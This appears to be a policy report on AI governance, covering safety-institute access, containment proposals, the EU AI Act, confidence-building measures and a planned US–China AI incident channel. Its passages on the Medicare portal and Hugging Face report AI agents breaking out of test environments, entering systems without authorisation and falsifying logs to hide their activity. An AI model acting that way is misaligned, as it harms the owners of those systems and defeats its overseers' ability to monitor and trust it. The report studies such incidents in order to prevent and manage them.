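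The reports describe a request and mention no legal order. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of the Politico story, says the companies still had to choose between disappointing the British institute and angering the White House. Anthropic had already said it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones. It is less certain that the request explains the missed test on 1 September. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says it does, but Mint says only that Anthropic "appears to have followed the request", and neither says when the White House made the request.

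The Trump administration lifted the block on Sunday 11 October, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The Telegraph attributed the decision to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The next day Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, so it is unclear from his statement whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1.

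One missed test is therefore confirmed, and there may be a few more among the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released on 22 September. The effect on trust may last longer. Business Standard describes the British institute as the best-funded government-backed body in its field, yet a request from another government was enough to put its access in doubt. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports Narayan's warning that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

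If a model can find weaknesses in American networks, the US government has good reason to want them repaired before the model goes abroad. But a review with no time limit can keep an ally from testing a model until after its release. A fixed period for the first review would address much of both sides' concern, though the reports of the reversal do not mention one.

### The scientists' call for an international body

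On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body to oversee AI models capable of cyberattacks. The body would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a registry of serious security incidents, which should eventually be public.

The scientists also want new frontier models to be kept at first on "air-gapped" computers, which have no connection to outside networks, under independent oversight. They say organisations that develop or test cyber-capable models should adopt strict containment at once rather than wait for governments to create the body. They consider voluntary promises inadequate. In September six American companies had signed a safety accord with the White House, but it has no formal means of enforcement.

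A containment standard, unlike an evaluation standard, governs the conditions in which people build and test a model. This matters because in several incidents in 2026, models got out of poorly isolated test environments and compromised outside systems, including the AI development platform Hugging Face. NAAIMES already advises evaluators to switch off internet access where a test does not need it, but mainly to stop models from cheating. However, an air gap would make a test less realistic and perhaps easier for an agent to recognise.

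The registry would be a form of monitoring, which the network's joint exercises have not attempted. If it worked, an institute in one country could learn how a model had escaped a test environment in another and check its own. But a registry that relied on companies' goodwill would probably have the same gaps as the reports under the Hiroshima Code.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. CNA reports that he has argued the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not an existential risk from AI. The signatories partly agree. They called some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that stronger isolation could have prevented, according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, an article on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET.

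Even if LeCun's diagnosis is correct, containment standards still have a purpose, because they are meant to prevent bad engineering. But his diagnosis weakens the case for a new international body, since ordinary security rules and national regulators might be enough, at least in countries that have both.

### Could EU law serve as a template?

The European Union already has binding rules. Under Article 55 of its AI Act, companies anywhere in the world that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. They must also reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million,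 whichever is higher.

The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply. NAAIMES notes that the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the test measures what it claims to measure), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (another evaluator can obtain the same result). The joint exercises would have struggled to demonstrate external validity, because they used imitation tools and their marking was disputed.

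Four days before the letter appeared, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The Act does provide a legal duty to report incidents and a regulator with the power to punish, both of which the scientists want. But the reports go to officials, not to a public registry. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, which is when some of the escapes happened. The code asks its signatories to manage risks during development as well, so the gap is smaller for them.

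Other countries could copy the duty to test without copying the whole Act. They would still have to fill in the last two rows of the table above, because the EU has not set a common pass mark either. Under the code, each company states how much risk it will accept and must justify its decision to proceed. A worldwide version also looks unlikely while President Trump dismisses global AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". The EU can insist on its rules because few developers want to give up a market of about 450 million people. A smaller country with the same law would have much less leverage.

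## What are confidence-building measures, and which ones suit foundation models?

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) help rival governments show one another that they are not about to do something dangerous. They work best when both sides would prefer restraint but neither trusts the other, and do little when one side would gain by breaking the arrangement. Of the measures researchers have proposed for foundation models, crisis hotlines and incident sharing suit rivals best because they reveal little about how a model works. Joint testing could give stronger reassurance, but states need some trust to begin it.

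### From Helsinki to Stockholm

The American and Soviet governments opened a direct line in 1963 and used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. The term "confidence-building measure" entered diplomacy later, with the *Helsinki Final Act* (1975) of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), according to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Multilateral Perspective* (Puscas, 2024), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Thirty-five states signed the Act, including the United States, Canada and every European country except Albania.

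The signatories feared a war that started by mistake. An army that gathers 30,000 soldiers near a border for an exercise looks much like one about to invade, and a nervous neighbour might mobilise in response. The signatories therefore agreed to announce large exercises in advance, including their purpose, dates, area and the forces taking part. In 1986 the same group of states adopted much stricter measures in Stockholm. The U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) contains the text and a short history of the talks.

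| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before an exercise | 21 days | 42 days |
| Size that requires notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Soviet territory covered | A strip 250 km deep along its European frontiers | Everything west of the Urals |
| Observers | The host invites whom it likes | The host must invite every signatory if 17,000 troops take part |
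| Inspection | None | On request, with no right of refusal |
| Very large exercises | No limit | None above 40,000 troops without notice the year before, or above 75,000 without notice two years ahead |

Neither document was a treaty. The CSCE described the Helsinki measures as voluntary, while the Stockholm measures were "politically binding". A state that violated the Stockholm measures would damage its reputation but would not break a law.

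Inspection was the hardest point to settle. For the first 18 months of the Stockholm talks, the Soviet Union and its allies wanted general declarations, while NATO wanted concrete steps. The Soviet Union accepted inspections on its territory only in late summer 1986. Lundin, in a policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute, recalls that the military establishments of several countries had strongly resisted inspections, "not only in Moscow". NATO also compromised by accepting higher troop thresholds than it had wanted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*.

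A state that doubted a neighbour's declaration could name an area and ask to inspect it. The neighbour had to reply within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request. The inspectors had two days to inspect the area. The host could keep them out of sensitive sites but could not delay them by disputing the reasons for the request. It did not have to accept more than three inspections a year.

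The new measures soon had their first tests. At least a dozen Western observers watched an exercise in western Czechoslovakia in early 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *1st War Games Observed Under East-West Pact* (1987). Later that year, the Soviet Union announced an exercise near Minsk with 15,000 troops, too few to require observers. American intelligence suspected that there were more, so four American officers flew in and spent two days crossing the area by Soviet jeep and helicopter. They could not enter command posts, but they saw enough to conclude that the exercise was no bigger than the Soviet Union had said, the Los Angeles Times' *Stockholm Accord Permits Each Side to View Maneuvers* (1987) reported.

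A West German officer at NATO told the newspaper that the alliance had learned little about Warsaw Pact forces from its visits that year, but that this was "not really the point". NATO already had spies and satellites. It wanted to know whether the Warsaw Pact would keep to the terms when doing so was inconvenient, and in the first year the Pact did.

### When does reassurance work?

A simple game shows why this matters. Suppose two states, A and B, are each developing a powerful model. Each can either be careful, finishing its safety tests before release, or race. The table gives invented payoffs, with A's first.

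| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states do best if both are careful. But a state that is careful while the other races gets nothing, whereas a state that races gets at least 2 whatever the other does. So A's choice depends on how much it trusts B to be careful.

Let p be the probability A assigns to B being careful. Care earns A an average of 4p, and racing earns 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Care is therefore the better choice only if p is above 2/3. At p = 0.6, A expects 2.4 from care and 2.6 from racing, so it races even though it would prefer both sides to be careful. If an inspection or a frank conversation raises p to 0.75, care earns 3 and racing 2.75, so A chooses care. A's preferences are the same as before, but it now has more confidence in B. B faces the same calculation, so each state has to convince the other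 that it will be careful.

Some measures can also make misplaced trust less harmful. If early warning let A recover part of the ground it had lost, so that being careful alone earned 1 instead of 0, p would only need to be above 1/2.

If the payoff for racing against a careful rival rises from 3 to 5, racing earns 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Care would then be better only if p were above 2, and a probability can't exceed 1. Even if A were certain that B would be careful, it would earn 5 by racing and 4 by care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the earlier version an assurance game or stag hunt. Reassurance can't solve a prisoner's dilemma, so the states would have to change the payoffs, for instance with a penalty larger than the gain from racing alone.

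In 1990 the process that had produced the earlier European measures also produced the Vienna Document, which added annual exchanges of military information and allowed any participating state to demand an explanation for unusual troop movements. Many states tried to use this procedure in April and December 2021, as Russia built up its forces near Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*. Russia invaded two months after the second attempt. Its neighbours had been right to see the buildup as a threat, so there was no misunderstanding for an explanation to correct. By April 2023 Russia had confirmed that it no longer shared data on its forces with the 56 other participating states (Rosa Hernández, 2023), and Zagorski (2024) called the document "not operational".

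It is unclear which game the United States and China are playing over AI. A government that expects the first country with a much more capable model to gain a lasting advantage puts the payoff from racing alone at 5. A government that worries more about accidents, including its own, may put it at 3 or less. Evidence about the dangers could therefore build trust and might also persuade a government that it had overestimated the payoff from racing.

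### The six measures from the 2023 workshop

The workshop that Shoker and colleagues wrote up identified six kinds of measure for foundation models. The table describes each measure and the mistaken belief it could correct.

| Measure | What passes between whom | Mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Warnings and explanations, between governments or armed forces | A malfunction was a deliberate attack |
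| Incident sharing | Reports of failures, misuse and near misses, between developers and governments or through a third party | A failure elsewhere was deliberate, or could not happen here |
| Model, transparency and system cards | A model's uses, limits and test results, from its developer to any reader | A rival's model is much more or less capable than it is |
| Content provenance and watermarks | A record or hidden mark of origin, from whoever makes the content to whoever receives it | A fake video is real, or a real one is fake |
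| Collaborative red-teaming and table-top exercises | Findings and emergency procedures, between developers, officials and experts | The other side has no plan for an accident |
| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Test material and examples of requests a model should refuse, mainly between developers | The other side ignores dangerous uses |

Hotlines become more useful as software plays a larger role in military decisions, since a government may need to explain that a system went wrong. People also trust such systems too much. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The commander of a nearby ship had correctly judged that the aircraft was civilian, but he believed the Vincennes had the better identification system, so he did not voice his view.

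A hotline works only if the other side answers. After a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, China's military refused a call from the American defence secretary. Some researchers thought the military saw such contacts as a disadvantage, while another thought officers feared blame for passing on bad news. The United States said in September 2026 that it had agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents, and this channel will face the same problem in a crisis.

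Incident sharing draws on aviation and cybersecurity, where organisations report near misses so that others can avoid them. It suits foundation models because developers in different countries build similar systems and may run into similar faults. In 2023, public incident databases relied mostly on journalism, so they would probably miss an accident inside a laboratory. Workshop participants could not settle what counts as an incident or why anyone would report one. They suggested distinguishing dangerous new abilities, such as designing a biochemical agent, from large-scale misuse, such as a disinformation campaign.

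Other industries use anonymous data, confidentiality agreements and trusted third parties to protect those who report incidents. By 2026, EU law required some incident reports, but in October scientists were still asking for an international registry.

Cards are documents in which a developer describes a model and the results of its tests. As of 2026, they are probably the most established of the six measures, because leading developers publish them with new models. A reader can use a card without access to the model and learns too little from it to copy the model, but usually cannot check the claims. Shoker and colleagues add that cards often describe the base model, while the public can use only a version the developer has trained further to be safer. A rival has reasons to exaggerate or understate what its base model can do, so a card alone should not change another government's opinion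 much.

Content provenance deals with the narrower problem of faked media, such as the March 2022 video that showed President Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. An industry coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC has developed a standard for attaching a cryptographic record of its origin and edits to a file. Watermarks are weaker because paraphrasing can remove one from a text, compression can destroy one in an image, and a forger can add one to authentic material.

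Some states may also prefer untraceable content, and even companies have been slow to adopt marking, as the first reports under the Hiroshima Code showed. But a government could promise on its own to mark everything it uses in diplomacy, so that an unmarked message in its name would immediately look suspicious.

Joint exercises can provide better evidence than documents, because both sides see the result. In 2022, NATO's cyber defence centre brought together more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries for its Locked Shields exercise. Red-teaming a foundation model often requires little knowledge of machine learning, so diplomats and biologists could take part. In a table-top exercise, participants talk through an imaginary crisis and learn whom the other side would call and how fast it would act. Shoker and colleagues warn that even simulations are hard to organise where trust is low. The AI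 safety institutes have tested models together, but their network does not include China or Russia, and its members need less reassurance about one another.

Developers can also share datasets of dangerous requests, so that a small laboratory can teach its model to refuse them without hiring its own experts. Export law limits this in the most sensitive fields. American rules on arms exports cover some technical information about weapons, so many laboratories test only with information that the rules do not control. Refusals protect only against dangers that someone has already discovered. Countries with plenty of data, such as the United States and China, may see little benefit in exchanging it. By 2026 the institutes had got as far as joint guidance on methods.

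The workshop left out cyber risks on the grounds that they deserved their own forum. That was reasonable in 2023, when other bodies were already working on rules for cyberspace, but it is a large omission now that models have broken into outside systems during tests. Hotlines and incident sharing would easily extend to such cases. A shared set of hacking tasks would be more sensitive, because a rival could use it to train a model that is better at hacking.

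### When companies hold the information

In 1986 a defence ministry knew how many troops it was sending on an exercise because it had given the order. The company that develops a foundation model, however, usually knows the most about it. Shoker and colleagues point out that officials will struggle to reassure another country about capabilities they do not know exist within their own borders. Information has to pass from the company to its government and then to the rival government, and the company or its government may withhold some of it.

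Companies can also share information directly with one another, which may be faster. Shoker and colleagues suggest that some incident sharing could be as simple as an informal meeting between laboratories that already have professional ties. There is a precedent in space, where governments spent so long balancing openness against secrecy that commercial operators began to define good practice themselves. Puscas calls the results "unofficial CBMs". The operators wanted to protect their own satellites, and AI developers may have a similar interest in preventing an accident that would bring strict regulation on all of them.

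A company's safety commitment is less reassuring if its government can override it. The White House, for example, recently asked American companies to withhold models from Britain's institute. Chinese officials would have good reason to ask whether the US government supports an American developer's commitment, and American officials would ask the same about the Chinese government and its developers.

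OpenAI helped organise the workshop, and staff of Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face are listed as authors, although they wrote in a personal capacity. The proposals are practical because developers were already publishing cards, working on provenance and releasing some evaluations. But the developers' involvement may also explain why none of the proposed measures would restrict what a company can build.

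### What governments told UNIDIR

In late May 2024, UNIDIR brought together government delegates from every UN regional group and asked them to score possible measures from 1 to 4, separately for political acceptability and likely impact. The measures covered AI in international security generally, including weapons. The table shows some of the average scores.

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
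|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish good practice on testing and evaluation | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular talks between armed forces on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for the riskiest uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Create a new international mechanism for safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Create a UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

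Puscas warns that these results only illustrate the views of the states that took part, and that a larger group might have answered differently. The differences between the scores are also small. Still, the delegates rated a step that each government can take alone as the most acceptable, and one that would require a political commitment as having the most impact. Talks between armed forces scored well on both acceptability and impact, perhaps because they address a serious danger and require no commitment beyond the talks themselves.

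The delegates rated exchanges between experts more highly than new bodies, so their low scores for new bodies do not show a lack of interest in safety. Small delegations cannot staff many meetings, and one participant warned against "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions". Several delegates also wanted help to build expertise in countries that do not develop AI. A ministry needs staff who can interpret system cards and hotline messages to make much use of them.

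Some delegates worried that "AI" has no clear meaning, but others replied that governments had agreed on CBMs for outer space without defining a space weapon. European states began their work on cyberspace by exchanging lists of their national terms. Governments could do the same for words such as "incident" and "frontier model" with very little effort.

### Do they reveal too much?

States fear that openness will help their rivals, so the Stockholm Document let them keep inspectors out of sensitive sites. The American inspectors near Minsk saw no communications units and entered no headquarters, but they could still answer the question that mattered to them. A developer can likewise report that a model failed a test for help with biological weapons without publishing the test or the model's parameters. A government would reveal even less if it named the officials who must approve a dangerous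 system or defined which capabilities require extra approval.

Announcing a capability can reveal useful information even when the method stays secret. If one developer announces that its model can find a new class of software fault, others learn that the goal is achievable. Too much openness can also be dangerous. Shoker and colleagues give the example of sensors so good that submarines could no longer hide, which would weaken each side's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack and might make a first strike more tempting. Measures that explain behaviour, such as hotlines and incident reports, carry less of this risk than measures that display capabilities.

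### Can a state fake them?

A state can follow the letter of a CBM and still defeat its purpose. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, NATO members complained that Russia divided large exercises into smaller ones and classed some as regular and others as snap exercises. The Stockholm Document already exempted exercises held without warning to the troops involved from advance notice, and required observers only if they lasted more than 72 hours. A developer could similarly divide one large training project into several that each fell below a reporting threshold.

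States can also file false reports by accident. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, states submit forms on their laboratories and research, but Puscas describes these submissions as scant and inconsistent. Some states lack trained staff, and more lack the will to complete the forms. A government may submit incorrect information because it is in a hurry or its agencies have not consulted each other, and so arouse the suspicion that the forms were supposed to reduce.

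Suppose that, in the game, A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is careful, and B then publishes a reassuring safety report. If nine in ten careful states would publish such a report but eight in ten racing states would too, A's estimate should rise only to about 63%, still below the two-thirds A needs to choose care. If only four in ten racing states would publish, because the report would expose them to an inspection, the estimate should rise to about 77%, and care becomes A's better choice. A useful measure is therefore one that a dishonest state would be reluctant to imitate. Opening the area near Minsk at 36 hours' notice met this standard, but most system cards do not. The workshop proposed supporting the cards with collaborative red-teaming, in which outsiders can test some of the claims.

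### Do they take the place of real limits?

Some governments suspect that CBMs let powerful states look responsible while they avoid binding rules. The same argument arose in UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons. As Puscas records, the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted that CBMs must not replace a legally binding instrument, and Pakistan said that they are meaningful only alongside such rules. Britain argued that a binding instrument could not by itself achieve what CBMs do, and that states would need CBMs anyway to put a treaty into practice. Turkey wanted to start with CBMs and proceed step by step.

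The gradual approach has some historical support. The voluntary notices of 1975 led to the inspections of 1986, and Lundin argues that the measures agreed at the end of the Cold War helped prepare the way for conventional and nuclear disarmament. But better relations may have produced both the measures and the disarmament. The U.S. Department of State says that the Stockholm talks gained political impetus from the meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in 1985.

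A CBM can also act much like a limit. The Stockholm signatories could not hold an exercise with more than 75,000 troops unless they had announced it two years ahead, which restricted what an army could do at short notice without reducing its size. Puscas classes such rules as "constraint" measures and notes that states have agreed to them less often in multilateral talks than to measures that promote openness or cooperation. An equivalent for AI would be a promise not to begin the largest training runs without several months' notice. This would affect companies that now compete to release models within weeks of each other, but other governments would still need a way to check that nobody had started early.

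## How would governments warn each other of an AI incident?

The United States and China agreed on 25 September 2026 to create an incident channel, a standing line through which one government can warn the other of a serious AI event. By mid-November neither had said publicly who would staff it or which events it would cover. A government also can't warn of an incident it doesn't know about, and earlier that year OpenAI took at least six weeks to discover that one of its agents had entered an Australian government health portal.

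### The September agreement

The United States and China held official talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round in the United States in September, according to the Taiwanese news group UDN (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). Bessent focused on the channel for AI incidents when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the leaders' summit in Washington (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

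The White House published its account of the summit late on Friday 25 September, and China's State Council published its own on Saturday. The table compares the American text, as reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), with the Chinese text, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
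| Technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), a term the leaders "agreed to use" | AI |
| Forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

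The two sentences on the channel are very short and, apart from its name, almost identical, so the negotiators probably settled the wording together. The two armed forces separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). An AI agent's intrusion into a military network could therefore fall under either line of communication, and neither text specifies which one a government should use.

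The Trump administration prefers to call AI "super intelligence", which here does not mean intelligence above the human level. Trump wrote online that Xi "seemed to like" the name, Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported. China's foreign ministry did not confirm this. A spokesperson said only that China "respects the phrase used by the US side", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*, and Chinese officials continued to write "AI".

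The disagreement over terms is mostly harmless, but the White House applied its term to "the applicable emerging technologies" without listing them. A small open-weight model that a criminal has adapted for hacking might therefore count as AI for China but not as SI for the United States. The two governments could quickly settle this by agreeing on a list of examples.

### What became known in November

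On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would give American and Chinese evaluators a link that the network of AI safety institutes does not provide. However, China's public summary listed neither subject, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

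Bessent described the channel as a direct way for either government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. As of 17 November, EconoTimes had found no public information on who would staff it, what would count as a serious incident or what either side should do after an alert. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen two days later, Trump said that minimal safeguards would be positive but that the two had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

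That left the details to officials. UDN reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round and were preparing it as part of their trade consultations. This arrangement gives the subject the attention of two very senior politicians, but also exposes it to disputes over tariffs. Nor can a treasury secretary or a vice-premier monitor messages overnight for warnings about an out-of-control AI agent.

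### The steps before a warning arrives

If a laboratory in California were testing an agent and the agent strayed into the network of a power company in Guangdong, someone at the laboratory would have to notice and tell an American official. The official would have to judge whether the matter was serious and contact a Chinese counterpart, who would have to understand the message and reach both the power company and whoever was considering retaliation. The table lists what the governments would have to arrange in advance.

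| Step | What to settle | Result if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Report at home | Which companies must inform their own government, and how quickly | Officials have nothing to pass on |
| Threshold | Which incidents warrant a message abroad | A flood of trivial alerts, or silence |
| Contact | Who sends and receives messages at any hour | The message waits in an inbox |
| Format | What a first message contains | The recipient cannot match it to what its own defenders see |
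| Protection of details | What the sender may leave out, and how the recipient may use the rest | Companies and agencies hold back |
| Reply and escalation | How soon to acknowledge, and when to involve the leaders | The sender does not know whether anyone has understood |

Paul Triolo, who specialises in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. They could then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Domestic rules have to come first because a communication line between governments cannot compel a company to disclose an incident. The EU already requires such reporting, but its exemption for testing leaves out several of the incidents of 2026.

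### Eighty-four days in Australia

In one of these incidents, on 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI discovered this in August, but the Australian government did not learn of it until 10 September, 84 days after the access. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached records of individual patients.

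If OpenAI made the discovery between 1 and 31 August, 44 to 74 of the 84 days had already passed. Most of the delay therefore occurred because the company had not noticed the incident. No channel could have shortened this part of the delay, because nobody had anything to report. Better records of what agents do during tests might have shortened it, as might a test environment with no route to the internet.

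The remaining 10 to 40 days passed between discovery and notice, and this is the delay a duty to report could have reduced. Suppose the law had given OpenAI three days to tell the American government, which then had one day to tell Australia. Australia would have known four days after the discovery, or 48 to 78 days after the access. That would have been 6 to 36 days sooner, but still a wait of about seven weeks at best.

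Australia and the United States are close allies, their AI safety institutes belong to the same network, and an official in either capital could have found the right person by phone, so the lack of a hotline was not the main problem. The new channel between Washington and Beijing would not have covered this case. No channel could have undone the agent's access, and a company that investigates itself two months later may struggle to establish exactly what its agent read.

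The same delay would be much more dangerous between rivals. If the files had belonged to a Chinese ministry, its security staff might have found the intrusion in July and traced it to an American company, and nobody in Washington could have explained it until weeks later. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites Christopher LaRoche's observation in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how either government would assure the other in such a case that it was not under deliberate attack. A text from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing also warns that other states could easily mistake cyber incidents involving AI for intentional escalation.

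### The Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face in July came to light much faster. OpenAI's agents attacked the platform between 11 and 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. The speed was probably due mainly to Hugging Face, which noticed the damage and announced it.

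Even so, for four days the victim knew of the attack and the developer did not yet know that it was responsible. Between two governments, a channel would matter most during this period, but the government whose agent was responsible would have no reason to use it. The government under attack would need to be able to ask whether the agent belonged to the other side. Bessent's description covers only warnings from the government whose models caused the incident. The Vienna Document gave European states a right to ask about unusual troop movements, and a similar right to ask about unusual network traffic would be a modest but probably valuable addition to the AI channel.

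Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, VOA reported, citing Reuters. A government that relied on those logs might have unknowingly sent its rival a false explanation. A first message should therefore separate what the sender has confirmed from what it only suspects.

The true explanation might not have sounded convincing either. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how their test was scored. An official in Beijing who had just lost control of an important server might find it hard to believe that hundreds of American agents had broken in for that reason. Officials who had discussed such failures beforehand would be more likely to accept the explanation.

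### Which incidents should trigger a warning?

Triolo suggests a low threshold. He told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on incidents that cause grave physical damage or heavy economic losses, for example if an AI system hacked a hospital by accident and forced it to close.

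If the Medicare case had happened in China, Triolo's threshold would have required a message, but Chan's probably would not have, since the agent seems to have read files without damaging anything. A low threshold lets each side practice more and catch faults before they do harm. It may also produce many minor reports, each an admission that an American or Chinese company lost control of its software. A high threshold is easier for governments to accept, but the first real message may then arrive during a crisis, on a line that nobody has used before.

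Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has good reason to report an accident, because an unreported one could look like an attack. It is unlikely to report an attack of its own, but it might share what it knows about a criminal group that uses AI against both countries. Sisson adds that both leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command-and-control systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

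These proposals are compatible if the governments grade each incident and base their response on the grade. The levels below combine the experts' examples, and the deadlines are only illustrations.

| Level | Example | First message | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | An agent enters a foreign system and does no lasting damage | Within three days of discovery | Technical staff |
| Alert | An agent shuts down a hospital by accident | Within two hours | Technical staff and senior officials |
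| Emergency | An agent interferes with nuclear command and control | Immediately | The leaders, with technical staff advising |

The deadlines start at discovery, so they would not have helped with the first 44 days in Australia. Grading also has a drawback, because someone must choose a level while the facts are still unclear. It would be sensible to let the sender start with a high level and lower it later without embarrassment.

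Some events fit none of these levels. The Straits Times reported that Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash. A stolen model is especially awkward to report because the government with the most reason to send the warning may suspect the recipient of stealing it.

### What should the message contain?

Triolo thinks the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. They would save time because they could understand a warning without waiting for an expert to interpret it. They would also need permission to acknowledge a warning without a minister's approval, since waiting for approval could delay the reply, especially at night.

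A first message could be short. The recipient needs to know when the incident began, which network addresses the agent used, whether it is still active, whether anyone ordered its actions and what the sender is doing to stop it. Defenders can use the times and addresses to match the warning to the traffic they see. If the sender promises to shut the agent down at 14:00 and the traffic stops then, the claim that the incident was an accident becomes more believable, although an attacker could stage this too.

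The method of the break-in is more sensitive. Suppose the agent broke into the power company in Guangdong through an unknown flaw in software that American companies also use. A full account would help the Chinese company repair its systems, but it would also show Chinese intelligence how to break into American ones. The sender could give the times and addresses at once and hold back the method until the software's maker had fixed the flaw. The delay would leave the recipient exposed for longer, so the parties would have to agree on a maximum.

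Chan has suggested that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. The government receiving the information would also have to accept limits on how it uses it. A company will be slower to tell its own government about an accident if the rival government may publish the report or use it to justify sanctions. In Triolo's view, the channel could remain useful in periods of high tension, but how long it lasts will depend on how well both sides protect such information.

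LaRoche argued that the two countries still lack a common understanding of how to respond to a notice, so one of them could mistake a technical event for an attack. The simplest rule would be for the recipient to acknowledge every message within an hour, without accepting the sender's account of the incident. The recipient could then ask questions, or take the matter to a higher level if the traffic continued.

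### Why can a line exist and still fail?

Commentators have compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was in fact a pair of teleprinter links. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and their governments opened the line the next year to prevent such delays. Each side wrote in its own language, which reduced the risk of a hasty translation and gave the reader time to think. Operators at both ends exchanged test messages around the clock.

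One use of the Washington–Moscow hotline in 1967 closely resembles what an AI channel would have to do. On 8 June, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, and President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft from a carrier towards it. Soviet forces in the area could have thought the United States was entering the war, so Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going only to investigate. The message explained something the Soviets were about to see for themselves, and Johnson knew it was true because he had given the order. An American president dealing with a runaway AI agent might not know the truth and would have to rely on a company's account.

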